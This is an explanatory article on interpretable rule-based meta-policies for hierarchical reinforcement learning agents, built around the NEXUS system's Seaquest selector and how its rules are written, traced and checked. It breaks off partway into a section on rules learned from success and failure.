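# Rule-based meta-policies: choosing an agent's sub-policies by readable, mutually exclusive rules

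## What is a meta-policy, and why is a learned one hard to inspect?

A meta-policy, or selector, is the part of an artificial agent that chooses, based on the current situation, which of several trained behaviours controls the agent. Each behaviour, called a sub-policy, handles one sub-task. In a submarine game, for example, one sub-policy might steer for the surface to take on air, and another might hunt enemies.

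A selector can be a neural network that has learned from experience which sub-policy tends to work well, a short set of written conditions such as "if oxygen is low, surface", or a hybrid in which written conditions narrow the options and a network makes the final choice. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) built all three into one system, NEXUS, and compared them on the same games. Their case for written rules starts from something the network version lacks, which takes a little reinforcement learning to explain.

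### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state *s*, a description of its situation, and takes an action *a*. The environment returns a number, the reward *r*, and a new state. A policy is a function from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. The agent's objective is the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less:

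r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Emunds and colleagues set it to 0.99 in their Atari experiments, so a reward received 100 steps later counts for a little over a third as much.

Most of what follows depends on the action value, Q(s, a). This is the discounted total that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. Given accurate values for the best possible policy, acting well is easy: in every state, take the action with the largest one. The hard part is estimating them, and Q-learning is a standard method for doing so. After each step it moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′:

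Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α, the learning rate, sets how far the estimate moves. Any interesting game has far too many states to store these values in a table, so a neural network computes them from the state. During training the agent also sometimes acts at random (exploration), because otherwise it might never find out that an action it rates poorly is good.

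### Sub-policies and the policy over them

In this basic picture every decision lasts one time step. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) extended it to longer courses of action, called options. An option has three parts: a policy to follow while the option runs, an initiation set of states in which the agent may start it, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. In the paper's example of opening a door, the agent follows a policy for reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it. The option ends when the door is open, and its initiation set contains only states in which there is a door. Later writers often use "skill" to mean much the same thing.

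A meta-policy is a policy that selects among options. It picks an option available in the current state, the option runs until it terminates, and the meta-policy picks again. Options have values just as actions do: Q(s, o) is the expected discounted reward from starting option *o* in state *s* and following the meta-policy after the option ends. The framework doesn't require the meta-policy to be a network. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes that it can equally well follow predefined rules.

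Unlike the 1999 scheme, NEXUS selects a sub-policy again at every time step, so a single decision settles both when a sub-policy starts and when it stops. Under the 1999 scheme, what the agent does depends on both the current state and the option already running, which may have been chosen many steps earlier. An observer would have to recover that earlier state to explain the current behaviour. Because NEXUS selects again at every step, an observer needs only the current state.

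### Seaquest

The Atari 2600 game Seaquest suits this kind of agent because it consists of a few distinct tasks that interfere with one another. The player steers a submarine and fires torpedoes. JAXAtari's *Seaquest* describes the objective as rescuing as many divers as possible while avoiding or destroying sharks and enemy submarines. (JAXAtari is the re-implementation of the Atari games that Emunds and colleagues used.) Touching any of these enemies destroys the player's submarine. Oxygen runs down at a constant rate, and only surfacing restores it. A player who surfaces too late loses the submarine and a diver, and one who surfaces with fewer than six divers aboard also loses a diver.

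That last rule complicates the choice. Surfacing is always safe for the oxygen supply, but surfacing early is penalized, and there may be a shark to shoot or a sixth diver within reach on the way up. The NEXUS agent for Seaquest has three sub-policies, for fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing, and its selector must choose among them at every step.

The agent receives an object-centric state, a table of the objects in the scene and their attributes, rather than the pixels on the screen. *Intepretable Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Policy Guidance*, a 2025 poster by Emunds, Blüml and colleagues, presents the same design under the earlier name LENS and includes a sample table. Each object has a row with its horizontal position, its vertical position and a third number, apparently the direction it faces; one row is 80, 72, −1. In the experiments, the researchers supplied these tables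 directly and assumed that another program could extract them from the image.

### What a neural selector shows

The neural selector in NEXUS treats the choice of a sub-policy exactly as Q-learning treats the choice of an action. A network takes the object-centric state and computes one value for each sub-policy, an estimate of the discounted game reward to come if that sub-policy acts now. The selector then takes the largest:

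selected sub-policy = arg max over n of Q_meta(s, π_n)

where π₁, π₂ and so on are the sub-policies, and "arg max" means the one for which the value is greatest.

The 2025 poster shows these values for three moments in a game of Seaquest. At the third, fighting has a value of 395.02 and surfacing 405.52, so the agent surfaces. The agent is a hybrid whose rules had already excluded rescuing, which appears as 0.0. Its network then compared the other two values, as a purely neural selector would compare all three. The difference was 10.50, or under three per cent. The submarine had all its divers aboard and an enemy was close by. An observer can't tell from the two values whether the full load of divers decided the choice, or whether the agent would have surfaced with five divers or with the enemy a little nearer, because each value sums up the whole state in a single number.

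Even the people who built the system have to guess why it chooses one sub-policy over another. At the first of the three moments, an enemy is near and a diver is within reach, and fighting has the higher value, 156.10 to 151.42. Emunds and colleagues write that the network prefers fighting "likely as the diver is near the enemy". The word "likely" marks this as a guess, even though they can see the screen and both values.

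The values are somewhat informative because they share one scale, roughly that of future points, and a narrow margin hints that the decision was close, though the margin may also be smaller than the error in the estimates. But the values don't show which facts led to them, and those facts are also hard to find by reading the network. The network in the Atari experiments was small by current standards, with three layers of 64 units. Even so, connecting two such layers takes 4,096 weights, and no single weight stands for "oxygen" or "enemy nearby" in a way that a person could look up.

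A readable input is not enough to make a decision readable. The neural selector uses the same table of objects as the rule-based one, rather than pixels, yet its decisions are still hard to inspect. Emunds and colleagues note that the hierarchy lets an observer identify the active sub-policy but hides the process that selected it.

A hierarchical agent can still be easier to understand than one with no hierarchy. Klissarov and colleagues compare the forces at a robot's joints, which hardly anyone can interpret, with a sequence such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor", which a person can follow and correct. They add that only some hierarchical methods produce behaviour of this kind. The benefit depends on sub-policies whose names accurately describe what they do.

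### When the sub-policies have no clear meaning

In NEXUS, the designers decide in advance what each sub-policy is for by giving it its own reward. Much other research has tried to have the agent discover its sub-policies unaided. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced the best-known method, option-critic, which is designed to learn the options, their stopping conditions and the policy over them together from the task's ordinary reward. The designer specifies only the number of options. With eight options, the method scored higher than the original deep Q-network, a standard agent without options, in three of four Atari games, including Seaquest.

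An observer can know what a learned option does and still not know its purpose. When Bacon and colleagues cut the number of options in Seaquest to two, one specialised in sequences that included the "up" button and the other in sequences that included "down". They found this easy to interpret, and it does describe how the submarine moves, but it explains very little about why. NUDGE, an earlier system that plays Seaquest by logical rules for single actions, has six separate rules for moving up, which are to get air, deliver a full load of divers, reach a diver, line up a shot, dodge an enemy and dodge a missile. An observer who knows only that the "up" option is active cannot tell which of these reasons applies.

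Option-critic's update rule also tends to shorten its options. The update to the stopping condition depends on the advantage, A(s, o) = Q(s, o) − V(s), which is the value of continuing with option *o* minus the value of choosing afresh. When the advantage is negative, the update makes stopping more likely. If the selector always takes the best option, V(s) is the largest of the option values, so the advantage is never positive and the update never makes continuing more likely. Bacon and colleagues saw options shrink during training, which they thought unsurprising because single actions are in theory enough to solve any such task. They countered this by adding a small constant, 0.01, to the advantage.

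Other failures affect what the options do while they run. Emunds and colleagues describe options that overlap and agents that end up using only one option, and they cite both problems as reasons to define sub-policies explicitly. *The Termination Critic* (2019) describes learning where options should stop by making their end points predictable, and reports that this kept options from collapsing onto the same policy even when they all pursued the same reward. Still, in a 2025 review of the literature, Klissarov and colleagues write that it remains unclear what counts as a good decomposition. They also warn that discovering one can take more data and computation than solving the task without hierarchy.

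The most recent evidence on option-critic is less favorable. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) examines why its performance improves as one adds options. The learned stopping condition contributed nothing, since the improvement remained when every option was forced to stop at every step. The policy inside an option also hardly explores, so in a given state it can keep choosing the first action that looked good and never update again. This happened in three fifths of states in a typical option. Adding options improved none of them individually, but it reduced the chance that all of them would fail in the same state from 59% to 4%, and performance improved as that chance fell. With exploration restored, a single option could solve the task.

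If that is right, the options in such an agent are largely interchangeable, and an observer who knows which one is active learns almost nothing about what the agent is trying to do. With well-separated sub-policies, the observer would at least know what the agent is doing, though not why. The finding concerns one algorithm and does not show that every discovered hierarchy behaves this way. It does make re-selecting a sub-policy at every step, as NEXUS does, seem like less of a loss, since the learned stopping condition gave no benefit in this case.

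### Readable by construction, or explained afterwards

Even when the sub-policies are well separated, the selector's choices still need to be made understandable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), a review of more than 250 papers, distinguishes two broad ways to do this. An intrinsic explanation comes from the policy's own form. If the policy is a set of rules, for example, one can explain a decision by reading them. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method, applied after training to a policy that wasn't designed to be readable. One common post-hoc approach trains a second, simpler model to imitate the policy.

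Saulières classes hierarchical policies as readable, and they make up 20 of the 54 works he lists in that category. This is generous to hierarchy itself, since he also says its original purpose was better performance and generalisation, and he counts only 12 of the 20 as concerned with interpretability. In a two-level agent with a neural selector, the division into sub-policies is readable, but the selector's choice between them is not. The rule-based form of NEXUS replaces that selector with mutually exclusive conditions, so each choice can be traced to one condition.

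A rule-based agent's meta-policy is readable by construction because the list of rules itself chooses the sub-policy. A researcher can also fit a list of rules to a trained neural selector, and the result may look just the same. But the network still makes the choice, and in some states the fitted list may pick a different sub-policy from the one the network picks.

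## How can each choice be traced to exactly one rule?

A rule-based selector is a set of rules, each pairing a condition with the sub-policy that runs when the condition holds. Emunds and colleagues write rule *k* as (Aₖ, π₍ₖ₎), where Aₖ is the set of all states in which its condition holds. If the condition is "oxygen is below 10", then Aₖ contains every state of the game with an oxygen reading under 10, regardless of where the enemies and divers are.

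They require that no two of these sets have a state in common:

Aᵢ ∩ Aⱼ = ∅ for all i ≠ j

If two rules applied in the same state, and one selected surfacing while the other selected fighting, something outside the two rules would have to determine the choice, because the agent can run only one sub-policy at a time. An observer who checked the conditions would see that both held, but not why the agent followed one rule over the other. This can't happen if the sets of states the rules cover are disjoint, because at most one condition holds in any state.

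But "at most one" still allows none. A selector with the single rule "if oxygen is below 10, surface" has no overlaps, and it would leave the submarine without a sub-policy for most of the game. To get exactly one rule per state, the sets must also cover the whole state space S:

A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₘ = S

Coverage follows from Emunds and colleagues' description of the selector as a function from states to sub-policies, since a function must have a value for every state. They don't list it as a separate requirement, but stating it is useful because disjointness and coverage can fail separately. For example, the rules "below 10, surface" and "above 10, fight" don't cover the state in which oxygen is exactly 10. Changing the tests to "10 or below" and "10 or above" covers that state but makes both rules apply to it.

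Tracing a choice to its rule also depends on the selector being deterministic. NEXUS explores during training, but in the published algorithm randomness affects only the actions inside a sub-policy. The rule-based selector always returns the same sub-policy for the same state, so an observer can trace its choices during and after training.

### The Seaquest program

The selector for Seaquest, which a language model drafted and the researchers edited, is a few lines of code built on four predicates:

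- O: oxygen is low
- D: all divers are aboard
- E: an enemy is close
- V: a diver is available to rescue

The program tests the four conditions in a fixed order. If O or D holds, the submarine surfaces. Otherwise, if E holds, it fights. Otherwise, if V holds, it goes for the diver. If none of the four holds, it fights. The last of these four rules is a default with no test of its own.

As written, these conditions overlap, although Emunds and colleagues describe them as mutually exclusive. For example, oxygen can be low while an enemy is close. Four yes-or-no predicates have 16 possible combinations, and more than one of the three conditions holds in 10 of them. Since each condition leads to a different sub-policy, all 10 would be conflicts if the order of the conditions didn't matter.

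The order of the conditions resolves all of them. The program stops at the first condition that holds and returns a sub-policy, so it reaches a later condition only when every earlier one has failed. Elsewhere, the paper describes the selector as picking the rule "with the highest priority", which fits the code better. The two descriptions agree once each condition is written to include the failure of the conditions above it. In the table below, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or".

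| Rule | Condition as written | Full condition | Combinations | Sub-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfacing rule | O ∨ D | O ∨ D | 12 | surface |
| Close-enemy rule | E | ¬O ∧ ¬D ∧ E | 2 | fight |
| Diver rule | V | ¬O ∧ ¬D ∧ ¬E ∧ V | 1 | rescue |
| Default rule | none | ¬O ∧ ¬D ∧ ¬E ∧ ¬V | 1 | fight |

The condition "O or D" fails only when both are false, so it holds for three of the four settings of O and D. Each of those three goes with four settings of E and V, which makes 12 combinations. Of the remaining four, E is true in two, V is true in one of the other two, and the default rule covers the last. The counts 12, 2, 1 and 1 add up to 16 and no combination appears twice, so the full conditions are disjoint and cover every combination. They give the sets Aₖ in the formal definition.

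The counts don't show how often each rule applies in play, since some combinations are much rarer than others. The surfacing rule covers three quarters of the combinations, but its condition seldom holds. In the hybrid version of the agent, which uses the same condition for surfacing, the submarine surfaced in 7% of time steps. This was 70% of the steps in which the rules permitted it, so the condition held in about a tenth of all steps.

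Changing the order of the rules changes the policy even if every written condition stays the same. If the close-enemy rule came first, the submarine would fight whenever an enemy was near, even when its oxygen was low. In six of the 16 combinations, it would fight instead of surfacing. The surfacing rule would still read "oxygen low or all divers aboard", but it would apply only when no enemy was close.

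Two of the four rules select the same sub-policy, so a log that records only "fight" doesn't identify which rule held. An observer needs to know the rule to predict what the agent will do next. If a diver appears, the submarine will keep fighting under the close-enemy rule because the threat is still nearby, but it will leave to rescue the diver if it was fighting under the default rule, which applies when there is nothing else to do.

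A designer could merge the two fighting rules into one, ¬O ∧ ¬D ∧ (E ∨ ¬V), so that each sub-policy had a single rule. The agent would behave the same way, but the log would no longer show which of the two reasons led it to fight. An observer would have to work that out from the predicate values, so it is simpler to keep the rules separate and record the rule's name.

### A decision, traced

In the final version of the program, "oxygen is low" means a reading below 10, and "an enemy is close" means one within 40 pixels. The table shows the trace for a state in which oxygen is at 8, an enemy is 30 pixels away, the submarine still has room for divers, and a diver is available. It also shows the traces for two variations, each of which changes one fact.

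| | Oxygen 8, enemy at 30 | Oxygen 12, enemy at 30 | Oxygen 12, enemy at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| O: oxygen below 10 | true | false | false |
| D: all divers aboard | false | false | false |
| E: enemy within 40 pixels | true | true | false |
| V: diver available | true | true | true |
| Rule that held | surfacing rule | close-enemy rule | diver rule |
| Sub-policy selected | surface | fight | rescue |

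In the first state, three of the four predicates are true, and the written conditions for surfacing, fighting and rescuing are all met. The surfacing rule comes first, so the submarine surfaces regardless of the enemy and the diver. An observer can trace this decision to a number. The reading was 8, below the threshold of 10, so O was true and the surfacing rule applied.

Raising the oxygen to 12 makes O false. D was already false, so the surfacing rule no longer applies and the close-enemy rule applies instead. The switch happens at exactly 10, because O requires oxygen below 10. Moving the enemy to 45 pixels away then makes E false as well, and the diver, who was available throughout, now affects the choice.

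A trace should include predicate values as well as the rule's name, because a rule can hold for more than one reason. The surfacing rule holds if oxygen is low (O), all the divers are aboard (D), or both. In the first state above, O = true and D = false, so the rule held because oxygen was low. A neural selector's action values can't show which condition led to its choice.

The program stops testing as soon as it has an answer. With oxygen at 8, O is true, so the program returns "surface" without checking for divers or enemies. A log of only the tests that ran would contain a single entry, O = true. That entry is enough to identify the rule, but working out what would have happened with more oxygen requires the other values too, so the logging code has to evaluate all four predicates itself.

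### Rule lists and rule sets

The Seaquest program is a rule list, a form that Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, introduced under the name "decision list". It is a sequence of pairs,

(f₁, v₁), (f₂, v₂), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ)

in which each f is a test and each v is an answer. The last test, fᵣ, is always true. For a given input, the answer is the v that belongs to the first test that succeeds. This form guarantees exactly one responsible rule whatever the tests are. There can't be two first successes, and there must be at least one because the last test never fails. The author of a rule list therefore gets disjointness and coverage for free, as long as the list ends with a default.

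Rivest suggests thinking of such a list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come early and the general pattern comes late. The Seaquest program fits this well when read from the bottom up. The submarine fights by default. If a diver is available, it picks up the diver instead, unless an enemy is close. If it needs to surface, it does so regardless of the other conditions.

The drawback of ordering the rules is that a person can't understand a late rule by reading it alone. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) illustrates this with a list for medical diagnosis. Its third rule predicts diabetes if body mass index is at least 0.2 (on the data's own scale) and age is at least 60. But the rule applies only to patients who match neither of the first two rules, so it also requires that the patient is not a smoker of 50 or over with a respiratory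 illness, and is not at risk of depression. A doctor who read only the third rule would expect it to apply to many patients who get a different diagnosis from an earlier rule.

Their alternative is a set of rules with no "else" between them, which a person can read one at a time and in any order. If exactly one rule matches, the model uses its answer. If none matches, the model uses a default, and if several match, a separate tie-breaking function decides. In their experiments, the default was the most common class, and the tie-breaker chose the matching rule with the best score on the training data. The default or the tie-breaker decided 14% to 22% of cases, depending on the dataset.

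Lakkaraju and colleagues accept that a tie-break makes a decision harder to interpret, so their learning method favours rules that overlap as little as possible. It still allows some overlap, and it measures overlap only on the examples in the data. Two rules can therefore still conflict on an input that the data did not contain, as Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) point out in *No silver bullet*. The stricter NEXUS definition allows no overlap in any possible state, including states the agent has never visited. Covering unvisited states matters for an agent that learns by exploring, because it tends to reach new states as its policy improves.

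Decision Model and Notation (DMN) is a business software standard for writing decisions as tables with one rule per row. Each table specifies what should happen if several rows match. *Semantics and Analysis of DMN Decision Tables* (Calvanese, Dumas and colleagues, 2016) precisely defines the options. Under "unique", the default policy, no two rows may match the same input. Under "any", several rows may match if they all give the same answer. Under "priority", the matching row with the highest priority wins, and "first" is the special case where priority follows row order. A table can also be declared complete, meaning that every input matches at least one row.

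In these terms, the formal definition of NEXUS describes a complete table with the "unique" policy, and the published Seaquest code is a complete table with the "first" policy. The "any" policy would not be enough for tracing, because it would allow the two fighting rules to overlap. The agent's choice would still be determined, but an observer could no longer name the one rule responsible. *Semantic DMN* (2018) leaves out the "first" policy on the grounds that the standard describes it as bad practice and that explicit priorities can achieve the same result.

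Still, writing the program as a list makes it much shorter. The Seaquest list contains four tests. Written as separate rules with their full conditions, it would contain 13, and each new rule at the bottom would have to repeat the negation of everything above it. Rivest proved more generally that if each condition may combine at most *k* tests, lists can express strictly more than unordered collections of conditions with the same limit. For example, the close-enemy rule needs only one test, E, in the list because its position implies the other two, but it needs all three on its own. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe lists and sets as equally expressive, which is consistent with Rivest's result because they place no limit on the length of a rule.

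One compromise is to run the list but display each rule's full condition. A program can produce these conditions by adding the negation of every earlier test, which gives a rule set with no overlaps and no gaps. This is much easier than learning such a set directly from data. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev knew of no method that guaranteed both properties in a learned set, and they cite a conjecture that the problem is harder than the NP-complete problems, which are already hard in the worst case.

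The full condition matters when someone uses the trace to explain a choice. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev hold that a correct explanation must consist of facts that guarantee the outcome, whatever the values of everything else. The written condition of a rule in a list often fails this test. In one of their examples, the second rule of a list matches because three features are true, but those features don't guarantee the outcome, since changing two others would make the first rule match instead and reverse it. Similarly, in the Seaquest trace, "an enemy was close" is not a sufficient reason for fighting, because in the first column of the table an enemy was just as close and the submarine surfaced. A sufficient reason is that an enemy was close, oxygen was not low and the divers were not all aboard.

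A rule's full condition can include facts that aren't needed to explain the choice of sub-policy. Suppose none of the four predicates holds, so the default rule selects fighting. Its condition includes the fact that no enemy is close, but if one were, the close-enemy rule would also select fighting. The agent therefore fights whenever oxygen is not low, the divers are not all aboard, and no diver is available. The trace correctly identifies the rule that held, but the shortest explanation of the *sub-policy* omits the fact that no enemy is close.

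Finding such a minimal explanation requires examining the rules after the one that held as well as those before it. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev consider it unrealistic to expect people to do this by inspection because the problem is computationally hard for lists in general, though existing software solves it efficiently in practice. Their objection is strong for lists with dozens of rules but much weaker for the Seaquest program, where a person can go through the 16 combinations.

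### Checking a rule program automatically

The simplest way to check for overlaps and gaps is to have a program go through every combination of predicate values and count how many conditions hold. A count of zero is a gap, and a count of two or more is an overlap. The program has to evaluate every condition separately, because the selector runs the rules as a list and stops at the first match, so running it would never reveal an overlap.

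The number of combinations doubles with each predicate. Four predicates give 16 and twenty give about a million, which a computer handles easily, but forty give about a trillion. For larger programs the usual tool is a satisfiability solver. It takes a logical formula and either finds values that make the formula true or proves that no such values exist. Two questions are enough:

- Overlap: for each pair of rules, can both conditions hold at once? (Is Aᵢ ∧ Aⱼ satisfiable?)
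- Gap: can all the conditions fail at once? (Is ¬A₁ ∧ ¬A₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Aₘ satisfiable?)

The answer should be "no" every time. With four rules there are six pairs, so the whole check takes seven queries. For the surfacing rule and the close-enemy rule, the query with the conditions as written is (O ∨ D) ∧ E. A solver would find a solution, such as O and E both true, which is the situation in the first column of the trace. With the full conditions, the query becomes (O ∨ D) ∧ ¬O ∧ ¬D ∧ E, which has no solution because the first part requires O or D to be true and the next two parts make both false.

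Overlap between the written conditions is normal in a list, so it is more useful for a designer to check whether each rule's full condition can ever hold than to check for overlap. If it can't, the earlier rules already cover every state in which the rule might apply, and the rule is dead code. The diver rule would become dead code if someone moved the default rule above it.

Both methods treat the predicates as independent, which can produce false alarms. For the faulty pair of rules from earlier, "oxygen below 10, surface" and "oxygen above 10, fight", a check of all four combinations would report a gap, where neither predicate holds, and an overlap, where both do. The gap is real because oxygen can be exactly 10, but the overlap is impossible because no number is both below and above 10. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which handles arithmetic, would report only the gap.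 Neither method can miss a real gap or overlap, because if every combination of predicate values has exactly one matching rule, then so does every real state.

Calvanese and colleagues object that a general SMT solver such as Z3 gives only a yes-or-no answer for the table and doesn't naturally identify which rules clash or are missing. Checking one pair of rules at a time identifies the clashing rules, since a "yes" then applies to a specific pair. Missing rules are a more serious problem, because the solver's example is a single uncovered state, while a designer who wants to repair the table needs the whole uncovered region.

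Their own method treats each input as an axis and each rule as a box in the resulting space. Overlaps are where boxes intersect, and gaps are what remains after subtracting all the boxes from the full space. If the submarine has room for more divers, the Seaquest rules can be drawn on two axes, oxygen and distance to the nearest enemy. The surfacing rule covers the strip where oxygen is below 10, and the close-enemy rule, as written, covers the strip where distance is below 40. The strips overlap in one corner, which contains the traced state, with oxygen at 8 and an enemy at 30. Giving the surfacing rule priority removes that corner from the close-enemy strip.

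The researchers tested their algorithms on large tables built from credit-lending data. Each condition in those tables concerns a single input, so applying the method to a game would take some preparation. "An enemy is close" depends on the positions of two objects, so the table would need a column for the distance between them. "Oxygen low or all divers aboard" would need two rows.

Checks like these long predate rule-based game agents. *Automated Consistency Checking of Requirements Specifications*, by Heitmeyer, Jeffords and Labaw, describes a technique from the US Naval Research Laboratory that automatically finds missing cases and nondeterminism in software requirements written as tables. Nondeterminism there is the same fault as an overlap with conflicting answers. Emunds and colleagues rely on a person reading the code. That is probably enough for four rules, but an automatic check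 would take almost no effort and would protect against later edits. It would establish only that exactly one rule applies in each state, not that 10 is a sensible threshold for oxygen.

### Rules that also decide when to stop

Since NEXUS selects a sub-policy again at every time step, the same rules that start a sub-policy also end it. A sub-policy runs as long as the state meets the conditions of one of the rules that select it. The submarine fights while ¬O ∧ ¬D ∧ (E ∨ ¬V) holds and stops at the first step where it does not. In the options framework, the probability that fighting stops is 0 in states that meet this condition and 1 in all others.

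An observer can therefore trace an interruption the same way as a choice. Suppose the submarine is fighting an enemy 30 pixels away as its oxygen runs down. The close-enemy rule still holds at an oxygen reading of 10, but below 10 the surfacing rule takes over, even if the fight isn't finished. In the log, O changes from false to true, and that change alone explains why the submarine stopped fighting.

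If the submarine has room for more divers, the surfacing rule stops applying as soon as oxygen returns to 10. The rule doesn't require a full tank, so the selector will then switch to another sub-policy unless the game itself keeps the submarine at the surface. A designer who reads "if oxygen is low, surface" might easily overlook that the same threshold also determines when surfacing ends.

Selecting at every step can also cause rapid switching near a threshold. If a diver is available and an enemy drifts back and forth between 39 and 41 pixels away, the selector alternates between fighting and rescuing. The behaviour may look erratic on screen, but each switch can still be clearly traced to its rule.

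The rule can also change while the sub-policy stays the same. If the submarine destroys the only nearby enemy and no diver is available, the default rule replaces the close-enemy rule, but both choose the fighting sub-policy. A log of rules would show the step at which the threat ended and the submarine went looking for another enemy, while a log of sub-policies would show only one long fight.

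## Where do the rules come from?

Someone had to choose every detail of the Seaquest program, including the oxygen threshold of 10 and the decision to put surfacing first. An engineer can write such rules by hand or correct a language model's draft. An algorithm can also produce them from the agent's successes and failures, from a neural network, or from a description of what each action does. The finished rules may look much the same in every case, but they exist for different reasons, which a trace doesn't include.

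### Rules written by hand

Nils Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* (1994) introduced a close ancestor of the Seaquest program, the teleo-reactive program, which is a rule list that selects actions. According to the textbook *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), a robot running one keeps checking the conditions while it acts, so an action such as moving forwards lasts until its condition fails or a condition higher in the list comes true. The NEXUS selector works the same way, except that its list selects trained sub-policies.

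*A principled analysis of Behavior Trees and their generalisations* (2020) notes that Nilsson's conditions and actions could also take arguments. A single rule could therefore cover "approach object x" for any x. The Seaquest program's rules take no arguments. They select "fight" without specifying an enemy, and the neural sub-policy chooses the target.

Behaviour trees, which are common in robotics and video games, arrange conditions and actions as a tree. One type of node tries its branches in order until one doesn't fail, much like a rule list, but each branch can be a whole tree, so designers can build a large selector out of smaller ones. The trace of a decision is a path through the tree, which takes longer to read than one line of a list but keeps related conditions together.

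Writing rules by hand requires someone who already knows how to do the task. In *Combining reinforcement learning with rule-based controllers for transparent and general decision-making*, Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2020) say that handwritten rules for autonomous driving always make it possible to find out why the controller made a decision, but that they scale poorly. They therefore have experts write the rules but leave some numbers open, and set those numbers by reinforcement learning. They also present this approach in a workshop paper, *Autonomous Driving with Reinforcement Learning and Rule-based Policies*.

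In Seaquest, this would mean keeping the rule "if oxygen is below some number, surface" and letting training find the number. An observer could still trace each decision to a rule and a threshold. But the threshold would be chosen only because it earned more reward than the alternatives, and nobody might know why it did.

### Rules drafted by a language model

NEXUS reduces the work of writing rules by having GPT-4o draft them. Emunds and colleagues gave the model the full text of a game's manual and a definition of the object-centric state that names its fields. They asked for three or four essential skills and a simple reward function for each. Then, in the same conversation, they listed the skills and asked for a function that chooses one at each time step. They could correct the first answer before making this second request. They produced the drafts for Seaquest and Kangaroo, another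 Atari game, on the ChatGPT website on 21 July 2025. For Crafter, a survival game with elements of Minecraft, they asked for the skills and the selection function in a single request and wrote the rewards themselves.

None of the requests asked for mutually exclusive conditions or for a rule list with a default. GPT-4o wrote each selector as such a list anyway, so each draft selects exactly one sub-policy in every state.

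The table compares the draft for Seaquest with the published program.

| Position | GPT-4o's draft | Published program |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | threat near: avoid it | oxygen below 10, or all divers aboard: surface |
| 2 | oxygen below 20 or six divers aboard, and not at the surface: surface | enemy within 40 pixels: fight |
| 3 | enemies nearby: fight | diver available: rescue |
| 4 | otherwise: collect divers | otherwise: fight |

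Unusually, Emunds and colleagues publish a list of their edits. For this selector, they describe the change as "same conditions", with thresholds set and priorities reordered. But the table shows that they also removed the obstacle-avoidance skill, dropped the test for being at the surface, and made fighting the default instead of collecting divers.

These edits change what the agent does in ordinary situations. In the state traced earlier, with oxygen at 12 and an enemy 30 pixels away, the published program selects fighting. The draft would select avoidance if the enemy counted as a threat, and otherwise surfacing, because 12 is below its threshold of 20.

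The draft also contains mistakes that are hard to spot by reading the rules alone. It calculates the number of divers aboard as six minus the number of divers with valid positions. If those are the positions of divers in the water, as the field's name suggests, the draft counts six divers aboard whenever the water is empty. The submarine would then surface even with nobody aboard, which the game penalizes. An automatic check for overlaps and gaps would miss this, because the rule "if six divers are aboard, surface" is fine and only the count is wrong.

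The test for a nearby threat is also weak. It uses the same collision checks that the draft's reward function uses to detect hits on the submarine so, taken literally, it would make the agent start avoiding an enemy only after touching it.

The draft for Kangaroo, a game in which a mother kangaroo climbs platforms to rescue her baby, has a similar problem. GPT-4o's selector switches to avoiding obstacles when an apple or a monkey is within a distance of 1.0, which is practically contact because the game measures distance in pixels. The draft also refers to a list of apple positions that is missing from the state definition GPT-4o was given. In the final program, the researchers set the distance thresholds to 35 and 50 pixels. They also removed a rule for reaching the baby because they had merged that skill with climbing.

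For Crafter, GPT-4o drafted rules that put survival first. If food, drink or energy was at 2 or below, the agent should eat, drink or sleep. If not, it should fight any nearby enemy, provided its health was above 3. Gathering resources came next, then crafting tools, with exploration as the default. Emunds and colleagues moved combat ahead of survival and crafting ahead of gathering, and they changed the thresholds. They also had to write several of the tests, since the draft used conditions such as "enemy nearby" without defining them.

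The list of edits includes no reasons, but some are easy to guess. According to the game description in the prompt, health falls only when food, drink or energy reaches zero, so an enemy beside the agent is a more immediate danger than food at 2. An agent following the draft would keep gathering as long as it needed a tool and had resources nearby, even if it already had enough to craft one.

The trace "oxygen was 8, so the surfacing rule held" reports a rule that came from GPT-4o and a researcher. GPT-4o drew the idea of surfacing for air from the manual and from whatever it had learned in training. The researcher set the threshold at 10 and decided that low oxygen matters more than a nearby enemy. The agent contributed nothing to the rule, because the researchers fixed the rules before the agent was trained, and training changed only the sub-policies. The trace therefore shows what people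 wanted the agent to do in that state, which may differ from what experience would have taught it. An observer can use the trace to check that the agent follows its designers' intentions, but not to judge whether those intentions were good.

GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so its mistakes don't show the limits of language models in 2026. A newer model would probably notice that a field doesn't exist. But the manual and the field names don't specify how many pixels away an enemy becomes dangerous, so any model would have to guess unless it could also see the game being played.

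SCALAR, a 2026 system, provides feedback of this kind. A language model proposes skills with preconditions, effects and rewards, and the system revises these specifications using recordings of the agent's attempts. Emunds and colleagues suggest that the same method could automate the checking that NEXUS leaves to a person.

### Rules learned from success and failure

Rules can also come from the agent's own experience. In *Detect, Understand, Act*, Mitchener, Tuckey and colleagues (2022) built a system that learns a readable selector from a record of which attempts succeeded. They tested it on Animal-AI, a simulated environment based on experiments in animal cognition, where an agent may have to climb a ramp or remember food that has gone out of sight.

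The researchers first trained nine sub-policies, including climbing, exploring and avoiding red objects. They also wrote the code that turns the camera image into facts about objects, such as which one hides another. The system then learned in three steps when to use each sub-policy.

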